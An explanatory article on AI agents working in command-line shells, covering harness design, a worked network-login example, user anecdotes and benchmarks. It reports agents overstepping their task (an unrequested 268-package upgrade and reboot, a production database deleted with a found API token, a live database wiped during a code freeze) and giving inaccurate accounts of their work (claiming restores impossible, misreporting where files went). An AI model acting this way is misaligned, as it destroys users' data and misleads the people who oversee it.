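# How well language models use the command line: what anecdotes, benchmarks and working records show

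## How a language model works in a shell

A shell is a program, such as bash, that takes typed commands and runs them on a computer. People who maintain computers use shells to install software, repair configurations and manage remote machines. Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. A shell command is a line of text, so a model can write one, and it needs only software that runs the command and returns the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI work this way.

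How well language models use the command line is hard to judge from any single kind of evidence. A user's story about an afternoon's repair, a pass rate on a set of test tasks and a company's log of its agents' commands measure different things, partly because of how the models work in a shell.

### Commands, permissions and other machines

Most commands consist of a program's name followed by options. For example, `ls -l /home` lists the contents of the folder `/home` in detail. A program sends its results to a channel called standard output and its error messages to another called standard error, so `ls /nowhere` sends "No such file or directory" to standard error. The program also returns a number called the exit code. By convention, zero means success and any other number means failure, but the convention is loose. The search program `grep` exits with 1 when it finds no match, even though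 that may be what the user wanted to know.

Every file has permissions that set who may read, change or run it. In a detailed listing, `-rw-------` marks a file that only its owner can read and write. System-wide changes need administrator rights, which a user gets for a single command by typing `sudo` before it. For example, `sudo apt install nmap` installs a network scanner on Debian or Ubuntu Linux, usually after asking for a password.

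SSH is the standard way to log in to another computer over a network and run commands there. After `ssh anna@192.168.1.57`, the commands Anna types run on the machine at that address until she logs out. A container is an isolated, reproducible environment inside a computer. Testers like to work in one because a command that deletes every file in it normally does no harm outside it.

### The agent loop

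A language model can only propose a command, as *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains. Other software, called the harness, has to execute it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop inside a harness, issuing actions, receiving the results and choosing what to do next.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI. The harness first builds a prompt, the text that the model will read, from the user's instruction, a description of the available tools and a few facts about the machine, such as the current folder and the type of shell. The model answers with either a message to the user or a request to run a command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the command and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model, which uses the output to choose the next command. The loop ends when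 the model sends a message without requesting a command. One pass through this cycle is called a turn here, although Bolin uses the word for everything from the user's request to the final message.

The model and the shell exchange short messages. In the format that Microsoft documents for OpenAI's models on its cloud service, a request to run `ls -l` sets a time limit of two minutes and a maximum output length, and the reply contains standard output, standard error and an exit code. OpenAI's guide *Shell* advises developers to pass on the output of failed commands too, so that the model can work out how to recover. For example, a model that reads "command not found" can install the missing program or try a different one.

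The model learns about the machine only from the text that its commands return. It cannot tell that the disk is full or that a second user is working on the same files until a command's output shows it. This text accumulates in the context window, which is the most text a model can handle at once, and Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust the window by making hundreds of tool calls for one request. Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter substitute once its length passes a threshold, and an address or a warning from the first few minutes may be lost.

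The model also decides when to stop. Terminus 2, the reference harness for a widely used set of shell tasks named Terminal-Bench, requires each reply to contain an analysis, a plan, the next commands and an entry for whether the task is complete (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*). The model can judge this badly. When Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025, its researchers described an agent that had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum. It overlooked the units, searched for the peaks in the wrong place, announced a sanity check and then accepted a fit with negative peak heights.

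### Fresh processes and live sessions

Harnesses differ in what they preserve between commands. The simplest ones start a new process for each command and discard it afterwards. One of these is mini-SWE-agent, built by researchers at Princeton and Stanford with a core of about 100 lines of code. *Nano SWE Agent*, its entry in the Python software catalogue PyPI, argues that independent commands make an agent more stable and easier to run in a container.

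When each command runs in a new shell, the agent loses state between commands. If it sets a variable with `export TARGET=192.168.1.57` and runs `ping $TARGET` as its next command, the variable is empty. Claude Code works in nearly this way. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, it runs each command in a separate process and carries over the current folder, within limits, but no variables. An agent can avoid the problem by putting dependent steps on one line, as long as it keeps track of this limitation.

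Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes a different arrangement for developers who build their own harness. One bash process stays alive throughout, so the current folder and variables persist between commands. The process has no terminal attached (the text window in which a person would type), so text editors and password prompts do not work. To detect when a command has finished, the harness prints a unique marker line after each command and waits for that line to appear. If the command is a server, or waits for somebody to type "yes", the marker never appears. The harness therefore needs a deadline, after which it kills the process and starts a new one, losing the current folder, the variables and any running programs.

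Terminus, the forerunner of Terminus 2, gives the model a real terminal. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) describes a single tool, a live session in the program tmux, which the model operates by sending keystrokes. The model can use an editor, move through a menu with the arrow keys, open a second shell or answer a prompt. It can also get stuck, as in another of the launch examples, where Terminus with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to build the Linux kernel from source. It installed the text editor nano, couldn't operate it, and gave up, though it could have started over with another tool. The terminal tool in Sander, Pan and colleagues' *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the agent only 128 by 16 characters at a time, so the agent has to go back for anything that has scrolled past.

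Some harnesses now combine the two approaches. Bolin's January 2026 account of Codex describes a default tool that starts new processes. By March, in *Codex CLI Feature Flags and TUI Tuning*, Vaughan (2026) had described a setting that runs commands through a terminal as the most consequential one in the program. An extension for Pi, another coding agent, copies this design. It returns the output so far with a session number, and the model can later read more output or type input. This lets the agent handle servers, SSH and password prompts, but it also has to keep track of open sessions.

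Long output causes trouble in any design. When a successful command prints more than about 30,000 characters, Claude Code saves the output to a file and shows the model a short preview of the beginning. When a command fails, it shows the model about 10,000 characters from the beginning and the end and saves no file. OpenAI's platform also keeps both ends and marks the gap, according to Xu and colleagues. The line that explains a failed installation may well be in the missing middle, and the agent then has to notice the omission and rerun the command with its output saved to a file.

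### Finding a machine and logging in

Suppose a user gives an agent on a Linux laptop at home the request "find the computer on my network that accepts SSH and log in". A competent person would first look up which network the laptop is on, with `ip -brief -4 address`, and might get this:

```
lo        UNKNOWN   127.0.0.1/8
wlan0     UP        192.168.1.23/24
docker0   DOWN      172.17.0.1/16
```

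The relevant line is `wlan0`, the wireless card. The `/24` means the first 24 of the address's 32 bits identify the network, which leaves 8 bits for 256 addresses, from 192.168.1.0 to 192.168.1.255. The entry `docker0` is a private network for containers, and an agent that picked it would search 65,536 addresses in vain. An agent running inside a container may see only such a network, and must recognise that the user's machines are on a different one.

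The next step is to look for machines that listen on port 22, the numbered channel on which SSH servers normally accept connections:

```
nmap -p 22 --open 192.168.1.0/24
```

If the laptop has no `nmap`, and installing it requires a password that the agent lacks, a loop with the more common tool `nc` will do:

```
for i in $(seq 1 254); do nc -z -w 1 192.168.1.$i 22 && echo 192.168.1.$i; done
```

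This loop waits up to a second for each address, so it can take over four minutes. Claude Code's default limit is two minutes, so the agent must ask for more time when it issues the command. The exit code can also mislead. The loop returns the code of its last attempt, so if nothing answers at 192.168.1.254, the code is 1 and Claude Code treats the result as a failure, even when the output contains the right address. `nmap`, by contrast, exits with 0 even when it finds no machines. An empty list is weak evidence that the computer isn't there. Without administrator rights, `nmap` first tries two web ports to see whether a machine is up, and skips any machine whose firewall drops those attempts. The option `-Pn` turns this check off. The computer may also be asleep or use a different port for SSH.

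Suppose the scan lists four addresses, ending in 1, 23, 40 and 57. Number 23 is the laptop itself, and an agent that overlooks this can log in to the machine it started from and report success. `ip route` shows that number 1 is the gateway, which is the home router. For the other two, `nmap -sV -p 22 192.168.1.40 192.168.1.57` shows which SSH software they run and its version. If number 40 runs Dropbear, a small SSH server common on routers and storage boxes, and number 57 runs OpenSSH on Debian, then 57 is the likelier candidate. The user's own records are better evidence than the software version. The file `~/.ssh/config` may hold a named shortcut, and `ssh-keygen -F 192.168.1.57` shows whether the laptop has a stored key for that address. The user asked for "the computer", as if there were only one, so if two plausible candidates remain, the agent should ask which is meant. The Terminus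 harness is designed never to ask the user anything, so an agent tested with it has to choose.

To connect, a careful person working through a harness would write something like this:

```
ssh -o BatchMode=yes -o ConnectTimeout=5 anna@192.168.1.57 'hostname; whoami'
```

Plain `ssh` may stop to ask whether to trust an unknown machine, and then for a password. With no terminal attached, either prompt can cause an error or a hang. `BatchMode=yes` makes the command fail at once instead of asking, and the two harmless commands at the end confirm the login by printing the remote machine's name and the account. "Permission denied" often means a wrong account name or a missing key. "Host key verification failed" means that the laptop has no stored key for the machine, or that the machine's key has changed since the last visit. A key may change because the system was reinstalled or because somebody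 is intercepting the connection. Deleting the stored key clears the error, but the agent should ask the user first, because the user may know why the key changed and the agent does not. The agent also should not try common passwords on every device in the house, even though that might work, because the user has not asked for it.

What happens after the login again depends on the type of harness. If each command runs in a fresh process, the connection closes when the command ends and the next one runs on the laptop, so an agent that loses track can change files on the wrong machine. In a live session the connection stays open, and often only the prompt at the start of the line shows where commands now run, by changing from something like `anna@laptop` to `anna@server`. The request is complete at this point, although in 2024 an agent given much the same request kept working after it found the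 machine.

### Scoring the final state

To turn this example into a test, somebody has to define what counts as done. Pi and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task as having four parts: an instruction, a container, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid way to do the task. After the agent stops, a program called the verifier runs the tests on the state the agent left behind, such as files, settings and running services. For the network task, the instruction could require the agent to save the remote machine's name in a file, and the verifier would compare the file with the correct name. The agent's closing message and choice of method don't affect the score, so a scan with `nmap` scores the same as 254 attempts with `nc`.

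A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the pass rate is the share of trials that the verifier accepts. On Terminal-Bench, a trial scores zero if it fails even one test. In July 2026, Sander and colleagues ran an agent with the small model GPT-5-mini on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The agent passed 29.6% of its trials, but on average it passed 51.4% of the individual tests. The harness also affects these figures, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that results describe a model and harness together.

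In the same experiment, the agent solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once in three runs, but only about 16 (18%) in all three. The second figure is the agent's pass^k for k = 3, where pass^k is the share of tasks an agent solves in every one of k trials. Stronger models have higher pass rates, and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 71.5% in the same study when run as five cooperating agents. But even an agent that succeeds at the SSH task nine times in ten has only about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, if the attempts are independent.

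An agent can complete a task and also take unwanted actions, meaning ones the user did not ask for and would not have approved. A check of the final state can miss these. For example, an agent might switch off the router's firewall to make its scan work, or reset a password to get in, and then write the correct name in the file. The verifier would accept the trial. To catch the unwanted action, somebody has to read the commands or write a test for that particular damage beforehand.

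## What individual users report

In September 2024 Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, gave an agent almost the same request as in the SSH example above. The agent found his desktop computer and logged in, then carried on for about ten more minutes and left the computer unable to start. Most such stories are published as a few paragraphs written from memory, but Shlegeris also posted a log of the session, *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024), which contains the agent's messages and commands with their output, minus a few redacted names.

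### A login that turned into an upgrade

Shlegeris had built the harness himself. The Register, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, described it as a few hundred lines of Python that ran commands from Anthropic's model Claude on his laptop. Each command ran in a fresh process with a 15-second limit. The laptop held SSH keys that gave access to the desktop without a password, and Shlegeris's account on the desktop could use `sudo`. The system prompt, the standing instruction a harness puts before the user's request, instructed Claude to carry on without the user's help wherever it could. It also allowed Claude to install software without asking and instructed it to test whether it had succeeded.

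Claude first logged in to the wrong computer, a remote machine mentioned in the system prompt, and Shlegeris had to explain that he meant one on his local network. Claude then ran two `nmap` scans and listed recently contacted machines, but got nothing useful within the time limit. When a round of pings reached only the laptop itself, Claude wrongly concluded that it had guessed the wrong range of addresses. It looked up the laptop's own address, saw that the range was right, and used `nc` to try port 22 at all 254 addresses at once. One address answered, and Claude was logged in to the desktop within about three minutes of the first scan. This was competent work for a 2024 model in a home-made harness.

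Claude confirmed the login by checking the desktop's name. It then inspected the disk, the memory and the system log, ran a test container, and listed the available software updates. At 18:53, less than a minute after logging in, it began upgrading 268 packages.

The harness stopped waiting after 15 seconds, but the upgrade kept running on the desktop. A process list from 18:55 shows a second upgrade, started at 18:54 while the first was still running. By 18:59 the package manager had installed the new kernel (the core of the operating system), but some follow-up jobs were still pending. On Ubuntu those jobs add the kernel to the boot menu and build its initrd, a small temporary file system that the kernel normally needs to reach the disk. Claude wrote that an interruption at this stage could damage the system, and in the same message gave a reboot command to use only after the upgrade had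 finished. The harness appears to have run that command immediately, because the desktop dropped off the network at that moment and came back with an uptime of one minute. The system prompt had asked for one command per message, but Claude had written two, and the harness could not distinguish a command to run now from one suggested for later.

After the restart, Claude announced that the upgrade had completed successfully, but its own checks then turned up two signs that it had not. First, the new kernel was missing from the list of fully installed ones. Claude called this unexpected, then found the kernel's file in the startup folder and wrongly concluded that the installation was complete. It then ran `update-grub`, the standard command for rebuilding the boot menu. The output listed an initrd for each of the two older kernels but none for the new one. Claude took this for success and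 rebooted, and the desktop never responded again. A careful administrator would have run `sudo dpkg --configure -a` before rebooting, to finish the interrupted installation. The missing initrd is the most likely cause of the failure, although the log ends before anybody looks at the desktop's screen.

People break computers in much the same way. In *Ubuntu kernel upgrade borked my machine*, Holmes describes an ordinary upgrade that stopped a computer from starting. Holmes took an hour and a half to trace the fault to the new kernel, and solved it by choosing the old one from the boot menu. Shlegeris's old kernel was also still on the disk, so the same fix would probably have worked for him, but someone has to be at the keyboard to do it. An agent that works over SSH loses its only access when the remote machine fails to start, so it should be more cautious about rebooting than a person sitting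 at the machine.

Shlegeris would not have wanted the upgrade even if it had gone perfectly. He told The Register that he had expected the agent to find the computer and then stop. A Slashdot reader replied that the system prompt made this expectation unreasonable. The reader had a point, because the prompt required a command in almost every message, which left Claude no ordinary way to finish. Codex, by contrast, ends its loop as soon as the model replies without a command. Even so, permission to install software most naturally covers tools that the job requires, such as `nmap`, and hardly covers 268 upgrades on a computer that the user only wanted to reach. Another reader guessed that the original request had dropped out of the context window. That is unlikely, since Claude began to stray from the request within a turn or two of logging in, when the conversation was still short.

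Shlegeris was also away for most of this. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he wrote that he had walked off, forgotten about the agent and returned ten minutes later. Nobody approved the upgrade, but by the time the agent was working on the boot menu, Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue".

The log is also the only way to settle doubts about the story and correct errors in its retellings. The Register reported that the first SSH attempt failed, but it succeeded on the wrong machine. Neowin suggested that the agent kept going because of a programming error or a misinterpreted command, and left out the instruction to continue. Shlegeris himself wrote that the agent "edited" his boot configuration, which sounds more reckless than what it did, which was to run the standard command to regenerate it. Several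 Slashdot readers thought the whole story too odd to be true.

### Speakers, lights and a Raspberry Pi

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works independently, has given the best-known accounts of agents doing this kind of job well. In a post of 28 December 2025, he described how Claude Code had found the controllers of his Lutron system, which operates lights and window shades. According to the summary in Blockchain.News' *How Claude Code Empowers Lutron Home Automation* (2025), the agent located them on his Wi-Fi network, checked which ports were open and read the firmware version. It then looked up the documentation online and guided him through pairing, after which it could operate the lights, shades, heating and motion sensors.

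In January 2026 he went further, with an agent he calls Dobby. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) lists the sound system, lights, security, shades, heating, pool and spa among the things it controls, all through WhatsApp messages. Karpathy described how it connected to the sound system on the podcast No Priors in March (transcript on Versolexis). He told the agent he thought he had Sonos speakers and asked it to find them. It scanned the local network, found the speakers, searched the web to learn how to send them commands, and asked whether he wanted to try. He asked for music in the study, and it played. His interviewer counted about three prompts.

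The agent had to find the speakers and learn their commands, but they required no password, which made the job easier than it may sound. It also asked before it played anything, whereas Shlegeris's agent did not ask before it upgraded a computer. We can't tell from the two stories how much of this difference came from sixteen months of progress in the models, the different harness and instructions, or Karpathy being there to answer. Karpathy did not publish a log like Shlegeris's, and he withheld his email and calendar because he was "still a little bit suspicious" of the software.

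A reporter for The Verge tried something similar in early 2026, with less success at first. According to the article, which Digitpatrox reposted, the reporter asked Claude to find every device on the Wi-Fi network and build a control panel for them. The first version showed most of the devices but could not operate any of them, and over half of the names were indecipherable. The reporter then asked it to add the lights and shades connected through Lutron and Philips Hue controllers, and several attempts failed. Claude Code had handled Lutron devices for Karpathy weeks earlier, although the two households may have owned different models.

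Some cases are hard to classify as a success or a failure. In *Claude & Sonos*, Matt (2026) describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to repair the 29 Sonos speakers in his Houston house, which kept dropping out of their groups. The agent reported that all of them were on Wi-Fi, with the speakers' own wireless network (SonosNet) switched off, and that they had lost about 89 million data packets between them. During the repair several speakers stopped working, and Matt went around the house plugging in network cables. Everything worked in the end, but the agent then failed to play a song to celebrate and tried to play it on the outdoor speakers at midnight.

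A verifier that checked whether the speakers played in groups that evening would have passed this trial. But Matt evidently commented under the post that he was fairly sure his technicians had switched SonosNet off on purpose, because they thought Wi-Fi was more reliable, and that he had now undone their work. The agent could see the setting but had no record of the reason for it. It would have taken weeks of use to tell whether the new arrangement was better.

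Routine work gets much less attention. On his blog, Adam (2026) describes using Claude Code to maintain his home-automation rules, such as one that turns a camera off when somebody is in. The agent edits a rule on his computer, copies the file to the automation server with `scp` (which transfers files over SSH), reloads the rules and checks the result. A version-control system keeps earlier copies of every file, so a bad edit is easy to reverse. Because this workflow is uneventful, it is probably closer than Matt's evening to what most users see.

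A more ambitious repair story dates from June 2026. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, had disappeared from its owner's network, so no agent could log in to it. The owner's agent, which ran on a rented server, suggested moving the Pi's memory card to a second small computer that the agent could reach over SSH. The agent then read the card's update records and system logs, identified four faults and corrected the startup files. With the card back in place, the Pi rejoined the network and accepted a login.

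If the account is accurate, the agent diagnosed a machine that could not respond to any of its commands, which is harder than finding a speaker. As proof of the repair, the account prints the Pi's login message, which dates the previous login to Friday, 30 May 2026, but that day was a Saturday. Linux calculates the weekday from the date and would not get it wrong, so a person or a model must have written or altered at least that line. The repair may still have happened, but the printed output cannot confirm it.

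### Lost files and databases

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI, Google's counterpart to Claude Code. The underlying model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a Mashable report reposted as *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025). Gupta had asked the agent to move the files from some programming experiments into a new folder, according to Slashdot's account of the same report.

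AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* gives the reported sequence. The command that should have created the folder failed. The agent went on as if the folder existed and moved the files into it one after another. In simplified form, with comments after the `#` signs, the commands would have worked like this:

```
mkdir ../project        # fails, and the agent does not notice
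move a.txt ../project   # no such folder: a.txt becomes a file named "project"
move b.txt ../project   # b.txt replaces that file
move c.txt ../project   # c.txt replaces b.txt
```

When a file is moved to a folder that does not exist, the computer gives the file the folder's name instead. Each later file moved there overwrites the previous one, so only the last survives. Listing the contents of `../project` after the first or second line would have exposed the mistake while every file still existed. On this account, the commands were real and the agent was wrong about their results, although WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) calls the file operations hallucinated.

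A complete account would have to explain why no safeguard stopped the second move. PowerShell, the Windows shell that Gupta seems to have used, normally refuses to move a file onto an existing one unless the command includes `-Force`. The older Windows command prompt normally prompts for confirmation first. The AI Incident Database links to what it calls a purported record of the full PowerShell conversation, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* notes that Gupta's post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has since disappeared.

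Much of the coverage focused on the agent's apology, in which it accused itself of "gross incompetence". The agent also wrote that the folder command had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to an unknown location. The first claim matches the reported sequence of events, but the second does not, because overwritten files no longer exist.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about how much weight such explanations deserve, in a discussion that frontpage reproduces. One argued that a model has no access to its reasons and only imitates how a person might answer. Another replied that the model can at least reread the commands and output in its context window, some of which the user may never have seen. Both can be right. A model's explanation is a quick reading of the log that may be mistaken, so it needs checking against the commands themselves.

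Gupta concluded that he would pay for Claude because he believed it did not delete files by accident. Commenters in the same discussion gave counterexamples. One had asked Claude Sonnet 4 to remove a single function from a file, and it deleted the whole file. In another session, the same user saw Claude delete a file, notice the mistake and restore it without prompting. A second commenter saw Claude clear out a directory to redo a task that was already marked as finished. These users were mostly unconcerned because they had saved their work in a version-control system beforehand. Gupta's loss came from much the same kind of carelessness by the agent, but it was far more serious because no usable copy remained.

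A backup also mattered in the Replit case of the same month. Replit sells a service in which an agent builds and runs software for its customers. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It then told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that restoring an earlier version was impossible. According to ITPro, Lemkin tried anyway and it worked. The general lesson Vanlightly draws from the Replit and Gemini cases in *Remediation* is that the agents broke something and then could not repair it. This arguably understates the Replit failure, because the data could be restored and a customer who believed the agent would have given up on it.

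Similar reports continued through 2025. flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* collects complaints that Google's Antigravity, another programming tool, had wiped parts of users' projects. Docker describes two cases involving Claude Code and `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt. In the first, which Mike Wolak reported to Anthropic on 21 October 2025, the deletion started from the top of the file system. The log filled with thousands of "Permission denied" messages as the command reached system files that Wolak's account did not own. File permissions protect those files, but not the user's own documents, which the account can delete. Some weeks later a Mac user reported a similar loss, and the drive had already erased the freed space before anyone attempted a recovery. Docker has a commercial interest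 in telling these stories because it makes container software, which limits this kind of damage. Wolak's report is public, though, and anyone can look it up by its issue number.

The best documented case of 2026 happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. In late April it lost its production database, the live database its customers depend on. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, blamed an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. One request to Railway, which hosted the data, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Slashdot reports that the agent had found an API token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who had arrived to collect a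 car.

Shlegeris could have stopped his agent at any point in ten minutes if he had been watching. Nobody can step in within nine seconds, so any protection has to be in place before the agent issues the command. One protection is to make the agent ask for approval. Claude Code lets users decide which actions require it, and some programmers require it for fewer actions to save time (Fortune, 2026). Another is to keep powerful passwords and the only backups out of the agent's reach. Crane blamed companies that connect agents to live systems faster than they build safeguards. But he had already contacted lawyers, and had reason to stress his suppliers' failings over his own company's choices.

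### Why cases do not give rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen. Shlegeris's log proves that in 2024 an agent could find an unknown machine on a home network and log in, and that it could start another task after finishing the first. If Crane's account is right, a much newer model could still destroy a company's data in the spring of 2026. A full log can also show how a failure happened, which is often more useful than knowing only that it did. The missing initrd, the failed folder command and the stray token each point to a specific check or restriction that would have prevented the damage.

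These cases can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody counted the sessions without them. If agents destroyed something valuable in one session out of 100,000, it would happen ten times a day at a million sessions daily. That would be enough for steady news coverage, although a typical user would never experience it. A failure rate of one in a hundred could produce the same number of headlines if most victims didn't report their losses. Incident databases have the same problem, because they contain only what somebody noticed and submitted.

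Published stories are an unusual selection. A wiped database makes the news and a house controlled by text message gets covered on a podcast, but few people write about an agent that restarted a printer or one that gave up after twenty minutes. Matt said his chaotic evening was more fun than if the agent had succeeded on the first try, which may be why he wrote about it. One Hacker News user said from experience that deletions by Claude were "not a rare event", but people who have lost files are more likely to join a discussion about deleted files.

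Users also differ in how they assign credit and blame. Karpathy said on the podcast that when agents fail, he tends to see it as a "skill issue", meaning that he gave poor instructions or set the tools up badly. A user with this attitude credits the agent for its successes and blames himself for its failures. Gupta, by contrast, blamed the product and dismissed it after a single bad loss. The people with the most striking stories are also seldom typical users. Karpathy has decades of experience with AI, and Shlegeris runs an organisation that studies its dangers.

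The two groups of stories are also about different things. The successes mostly show whether an agent can do a task at all, which takes only one good attempt. The deletions concern what an agent does across thousands of attempts, where a single bad one may outweigh the rest. The same agent could easily produce both, so weighing Karpathy's speakers against Crane's database teaches a reader little about either. Estimating how often agents succeed requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of every attempt, including the unremarkable ones.

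## Tests of single commands, routine administration and network tasks

In the simplest controlled test, a system reads one sentence and writes one shell command. Harder tests add feedback, multi-step tasks, and whole services to set up or repair.

### From a sentence to a command

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *NL2Bash*, published a collection of examples that several later tests reuse. They hired ten freelancers to copy commands from forums, tutorials and course pages and to pair each with a one-sentence description. After cleaning, 9,305 pairs remained. One sentence asks for the five largest files in the current folder and its subfolders, and the collection pairs it with several commands, including these:

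```
find . -type f -printf '%s %p\n' | sort -rn | head -n5
du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5
```

Both commands list sizes, put the largest first and keep five lines. But `du` lists folders as well as files, so the second command normally puts the current folder at the top. Errors like this later turned out to be common.

A sentence can have many correct translations, so Lin and colleagues had three freelancers read the answers and vote on them instead of just comparing each answer with a stored command. Nobody ran the commands. The best system, a neural network, got the complete command right for 36% of the sentences. For 49% it got the structure right, meaning the programs and options but not necessarily details such as file names. Lin and colleagues thought this was already good enough to be useful in a well-designed interface.

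*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) went further and ran the commands. It adapted 200 of the more complex NL2Bash examples and left out any that used `ssh` or `sudo`, so its scores don't cover remote logins or changes that need administrator rights. The verifier compared the output and any changed files with those of a reference command. GPT-4 passed 34.0% of the tasks with a single command, and 48.5% when it could see the output and try up to ten times. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and cheaper model, did about as well (34.5% and 46.5%).

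These figures overstate the agents' ability in one respect, because the harness ended a trial as soon as an answer was correct, so the model never had to decide whether it had finished. In another set-up, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its reasoning and decide when to stop, and its pass rate fell to 20.5%. The prompts also differed, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole drop.

In other respects the test was much too harsh. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) checked all 224 examples in InterCode by hand, 24 more than Yang and colleagues had reported using. They found 11 duplicates and 102 examples with at least one error. Some instructions were impossible or too vague to follow, some reference commands did the wrong thing, and some containers lacked a file or program that the task needed. InterCode's method of comparing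 outputs also failed to recognise about a third of the correct alternative commands they tried. For example, `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` both report the size of the current folder, but the first prints a bare number and the second prints something like `1.2M`.

Westenfelder and colleagues repaired what they could, added examples of their own and scored answers by whether the outputs meant the same thing. On the new set of 300 tasks, GPT-4o got 74% right in one attempt. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 68%, twice what Yang and colleagues had reported for GPT-4. The added examples may be easier, but flaws in the test probably caused much of the weakness researchers measured in 2023.

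Small models often failed simply because they surrounded the command with explanations or formatting. When a program stripped the extra text, the score of a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 12% to 32%. An eight-billion-parameter Llama, asked to remove empty folders, wrote a correct command but then added `rm -f /dev/null`, which deletes a special file that many programs rely on. This corrupted the container. In February 2025 Westenfelder and colleagues still advised people to check every generated command before using it.

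By 2026, one-line tasks were saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that the tasks could barely distinguish them. *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BashBench, a benchmark with 773 one-line tasks. Seven models, from a three-billion-parameter Llama to the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, all scored 93.0% on them. The remaining 54 tasks have format or timing requirements that models fail whatever their ability, so 93% is effectively full marks.

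The tests are also lenient. The one-billion-parameter Llama passed 89.9% of them, but only 84.2% of its commands had valid bash syntax, so more than one in twenty passed despite being invalid. The same model got only 12% to 32% right in tests by Westenfelder and colleagues. BashBench's 93% is therefore weak evidence that models have mastered single commands.

Its 179 longer scripts are more informative, because Yu and colleagues also ran each script through ShellCheck, a program that looks for risky patterns without executing anything. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote scripts that worked 91.1% of the time, but only 56.4% both worked and got through ShellCheck without a warning. A seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Coder, had the same 91.1% for working scripts and only 11.2% on the combined measure. Here is the sort of script that works in a test and can do damage later:

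```
cd "$1"
rm -rf build
```

The script is meant to enter a folder that the user names and delete its `build` subfolder. If a typing error makes the `cd` command fail, the script still runs the delete command, which removes any `build` folder in the directory where the user started. Writing `cd "$1" || exit` prevents this. Gemini CLI reportedly lost Gupta's files in much the same way, by continuing after a folder command failed.

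ShellCheck also flags style problems, and a script failed if it was flagged even once, so 56% understates how many of Claude's scripts were safe to use. Yu and colleagues' own model, which they had trained with rewards for passing ShellCheck, unsurprisingly did best, at 73.2%.

### Small jobs with several steps

Administrators often need several commands to answer one question. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models on 144 tasks in Ubuntu containers, one of eight parts of a broader test of agents. In some tasks the model had to find a fact, such as how many users have a home directory outside `/home`. In others it had to change the system, such as by making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own.

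The question about users can have a one-line answer if the agent knows that Linux lists its accounts in `/etc/passwd`, with the home directory in the sixth field:

```
awk -F: '$6 !~ "^/home/"' /etc/passwd | wc -l
```

The count includes many accounts that belong to background services. An agent that took "users" to mean people would report a smaller number and might well fail a task whose verifier accepts only one answer.

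GPT-4 passed 42.4% of these operating-system trials, GPT-3.5-turbo 32.6% and Claude 2 18.1%. Liu and colleagues concluded from the whole benchmark that even GPT-4 was not yet usable as an agent in practice. About 24% of the runs on the operating-system tasks ended because the model used up its turns or started repeating itself. Another 75% ended normally, but the 27 models passed only 10.8% of their trials on average, so in nearly two thirds of all runs the agent finished normally with the wrong result. This is worse for a user than an agent that visibly gives up, because someone has to check the work to find the mistake.

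Later scores on these tasks are surprisingly low. *AgentRL* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, averaged 45.3% over four runs, hardly better than GPT-4 two years earlier. The two figures are only roughly comparable because *AgentRL* adapted the tasks. The single-command tests suggest that faulty tasks or rigid scoring, rather than a lack of progress, may be keeping the scores low.

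Another result in *AgentRL* suggests the same thing. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on operating-system tasks passed 39.8% of them, and the same model trained only on a simulated online shop passed 40.1% of the operating-system tasks. If knowledge of Linux were the main obstacle, training on the shop should not have worked as well. General habits, such as following the required format and stopping at the right time, may matter more than that knowledge on this test.

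### Eight tasks on an Ubuntu server

*Specification and Evaluation of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Härer, June 2025) comes closer to the work in the SSH example. It reports results for four server tasks and four network tasks on Ubuntu 24.04, including reading the firewall's settings, producing a system report and scanning a local network for reachable machines with commonly used ports open. The model wrote a script, and the harness checked its syntax, ran it and compared the result with the expected one, such as a particular machine's address.

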